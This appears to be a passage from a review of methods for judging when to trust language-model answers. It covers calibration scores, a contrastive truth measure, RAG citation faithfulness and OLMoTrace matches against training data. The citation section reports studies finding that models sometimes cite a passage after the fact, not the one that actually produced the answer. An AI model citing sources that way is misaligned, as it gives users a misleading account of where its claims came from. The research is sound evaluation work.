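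For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the method's scores matched average accuracy better than those from temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting a model's probabilities (ECE of 0.006 against 0.096). But they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765).

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the method's ECE rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o confidently making false claims. That would fit the evidence that sample agreement misses consistent mistakes, but it doesn't fit their other results. They also measured the error rate as they accepted more answers, starting with the most confident, and it averaged only 0.002, so at most about 6% of the answers can have been wrong. The high ECE must therefore come mostly from low confidence in answers that the researchers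 had marked as correct, which means it is not evidence about confident misconceptions.

In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether a model keeps its answer when challenged. The model first answers from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. They then prompt it twice more, once to assume that its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and once to assume that it was wrong because the model misused them. An answer that appears in two of the three replies gets an initial probability of 0.67. The retrieved facts stay the same, so the test measures how readily the model abandons an answer. A model could give the same false answer all three times if the facts in the database were wrong.

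### Cancelling familiar wording

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove one effect of familiarity from a model's probabilities. A sentence made of common words gets a high probability whether or not it is true. Their measure, Contrastive Factual Evidence (CFE), compares the probability of the same claim $y$ after an introduction that describes a factual statement ($q_1$) and after one that describes a non-factual statement ($q_0$):

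$$E(y)=\ln q_1(y)-\ln q_0(y),\qquad P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E(y)+a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the log odds that a claim is true before one looks at it. The researchers average the logarithms over the claim's tokens and use five pairs of introductions.

Suppose a claim in rare words has an average log-probability of −3.0 after the factual introduction and −3.4 after the other introduction. For a claim in common words, the averages are −1.0 and −1.4. The difference is 0.4 for both claims, so if true and false claims are equally common, both get a probability of 60%. The common wording raised both log-probabilities by 2.0, and subtracting one from the other removed that increase.

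Srey and colleagues prove that such cancellation can improve calibration. Let the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If $a$ is right, the calibration error is at most

$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $s=1$, this limit is 0.35 when the errors are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. Finding out whether a model's errors are that closely related requires measuring them.

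The subtraction corrects for familiar wording, but not necessarily for a familiar claim. If thousands of pages present a misconception as fact, a model should assign a sentence stating it a higher probability after the factual introduction, and CFE will favour it. Despite its name, the measure uses no evidence from outside the model.

The researchers tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They calculated a probability from CFE and also tested a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". The CFE probability was better calibrated (average ECE of 0.115 versus 0.206), but no better at telling true statements from false ones (average AUROC of 0.689 versus 0.694).

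Much of CFE's low ECE came from staying close to 50% on a test with about as many true statements as false ones. Its Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%. When the researchers changed the proportion of true statements without adjusting $a$, ECE rose to as much as 0.4. With the right value of $a$, it could be as low as 0.04, but a user seldom knows what share of a model's claims is false. The statements also weren't chosen to separate familiarity from truth, so the test can't show whether CFE helps with popular falsehoods.

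### Citations that come after the answer

Chat assistants often cite sources for their answers. A model may choose an answer first and then cite a page for it, so a reader who assumes the answer came from that page may be wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the prompt and causally affected the statement.

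Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports this. The citation is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had drawn the answer from the document.

To detect this, they took short phrases from Command R+'s cited answers, added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model then cited the altered document in 57% of cases if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document. There was no control to show how often the model would have cited these documents without the added phrases.

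Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added that control. When they added words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, it cited them 100% of the time, because they had been selected for being cited. The high rate came from this selection and is not a sign of post-rationalization.

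Their main test used retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

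The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets that draw on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that draws on other web pages. None of these citations would have moved without the added words, because the prompt would have been identical to the original.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. They did not check individual cases by hand. But four words taken from a sentence do not support the full claim, so the new citation was poor under either interpretation.

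They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The result makes sense because a correct answer earns the same reward whichever passage the model cites. However, the agents had learned to search for themselves, and in this test they received fixed passages.

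An unfaithful citation can still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because a reliable page that supports the claim does so however the model arrived at its answer. But a model searching for passages that match its answer may overlook those that contradict it. Several citations would then suggest more support than the full set of passages provides. The second step of the procedure therefore has to look for contrary sources as well.

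### Matching an answer to its training text

Readers can also look for an answer's origins in the training text. For OLMo models, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 3.2 billion training documents for exact matches with parts of an answer, taking about 4.5 seconds on average. The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it.

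OLMoTrace finds the longest matches between a model's response and its training data, keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents. A user can open these documents and often follow a link to the original web page to judge how reliable the source is.

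A match proves that the words were in the training text, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the matching document caused the answer or supports it. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other documents that word it differently, and might have given the same answer without the matching one. Researchers would have to retrain the model without particular documents to establish their effect.

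A match does not by itself make a claim more likely to be true, since pages that repeat a popular error and pages that correct it can contain the same words. A user would still have to read the pages, judge which are reliable and check whether they are copies.

A missing match also proves little, because OLMoTrace finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code often prevented OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because it broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share.

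Matches may also lie outside the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2 32B. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. A small share is expected, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, but it still leaves users few matches for tracing where the decision came from.
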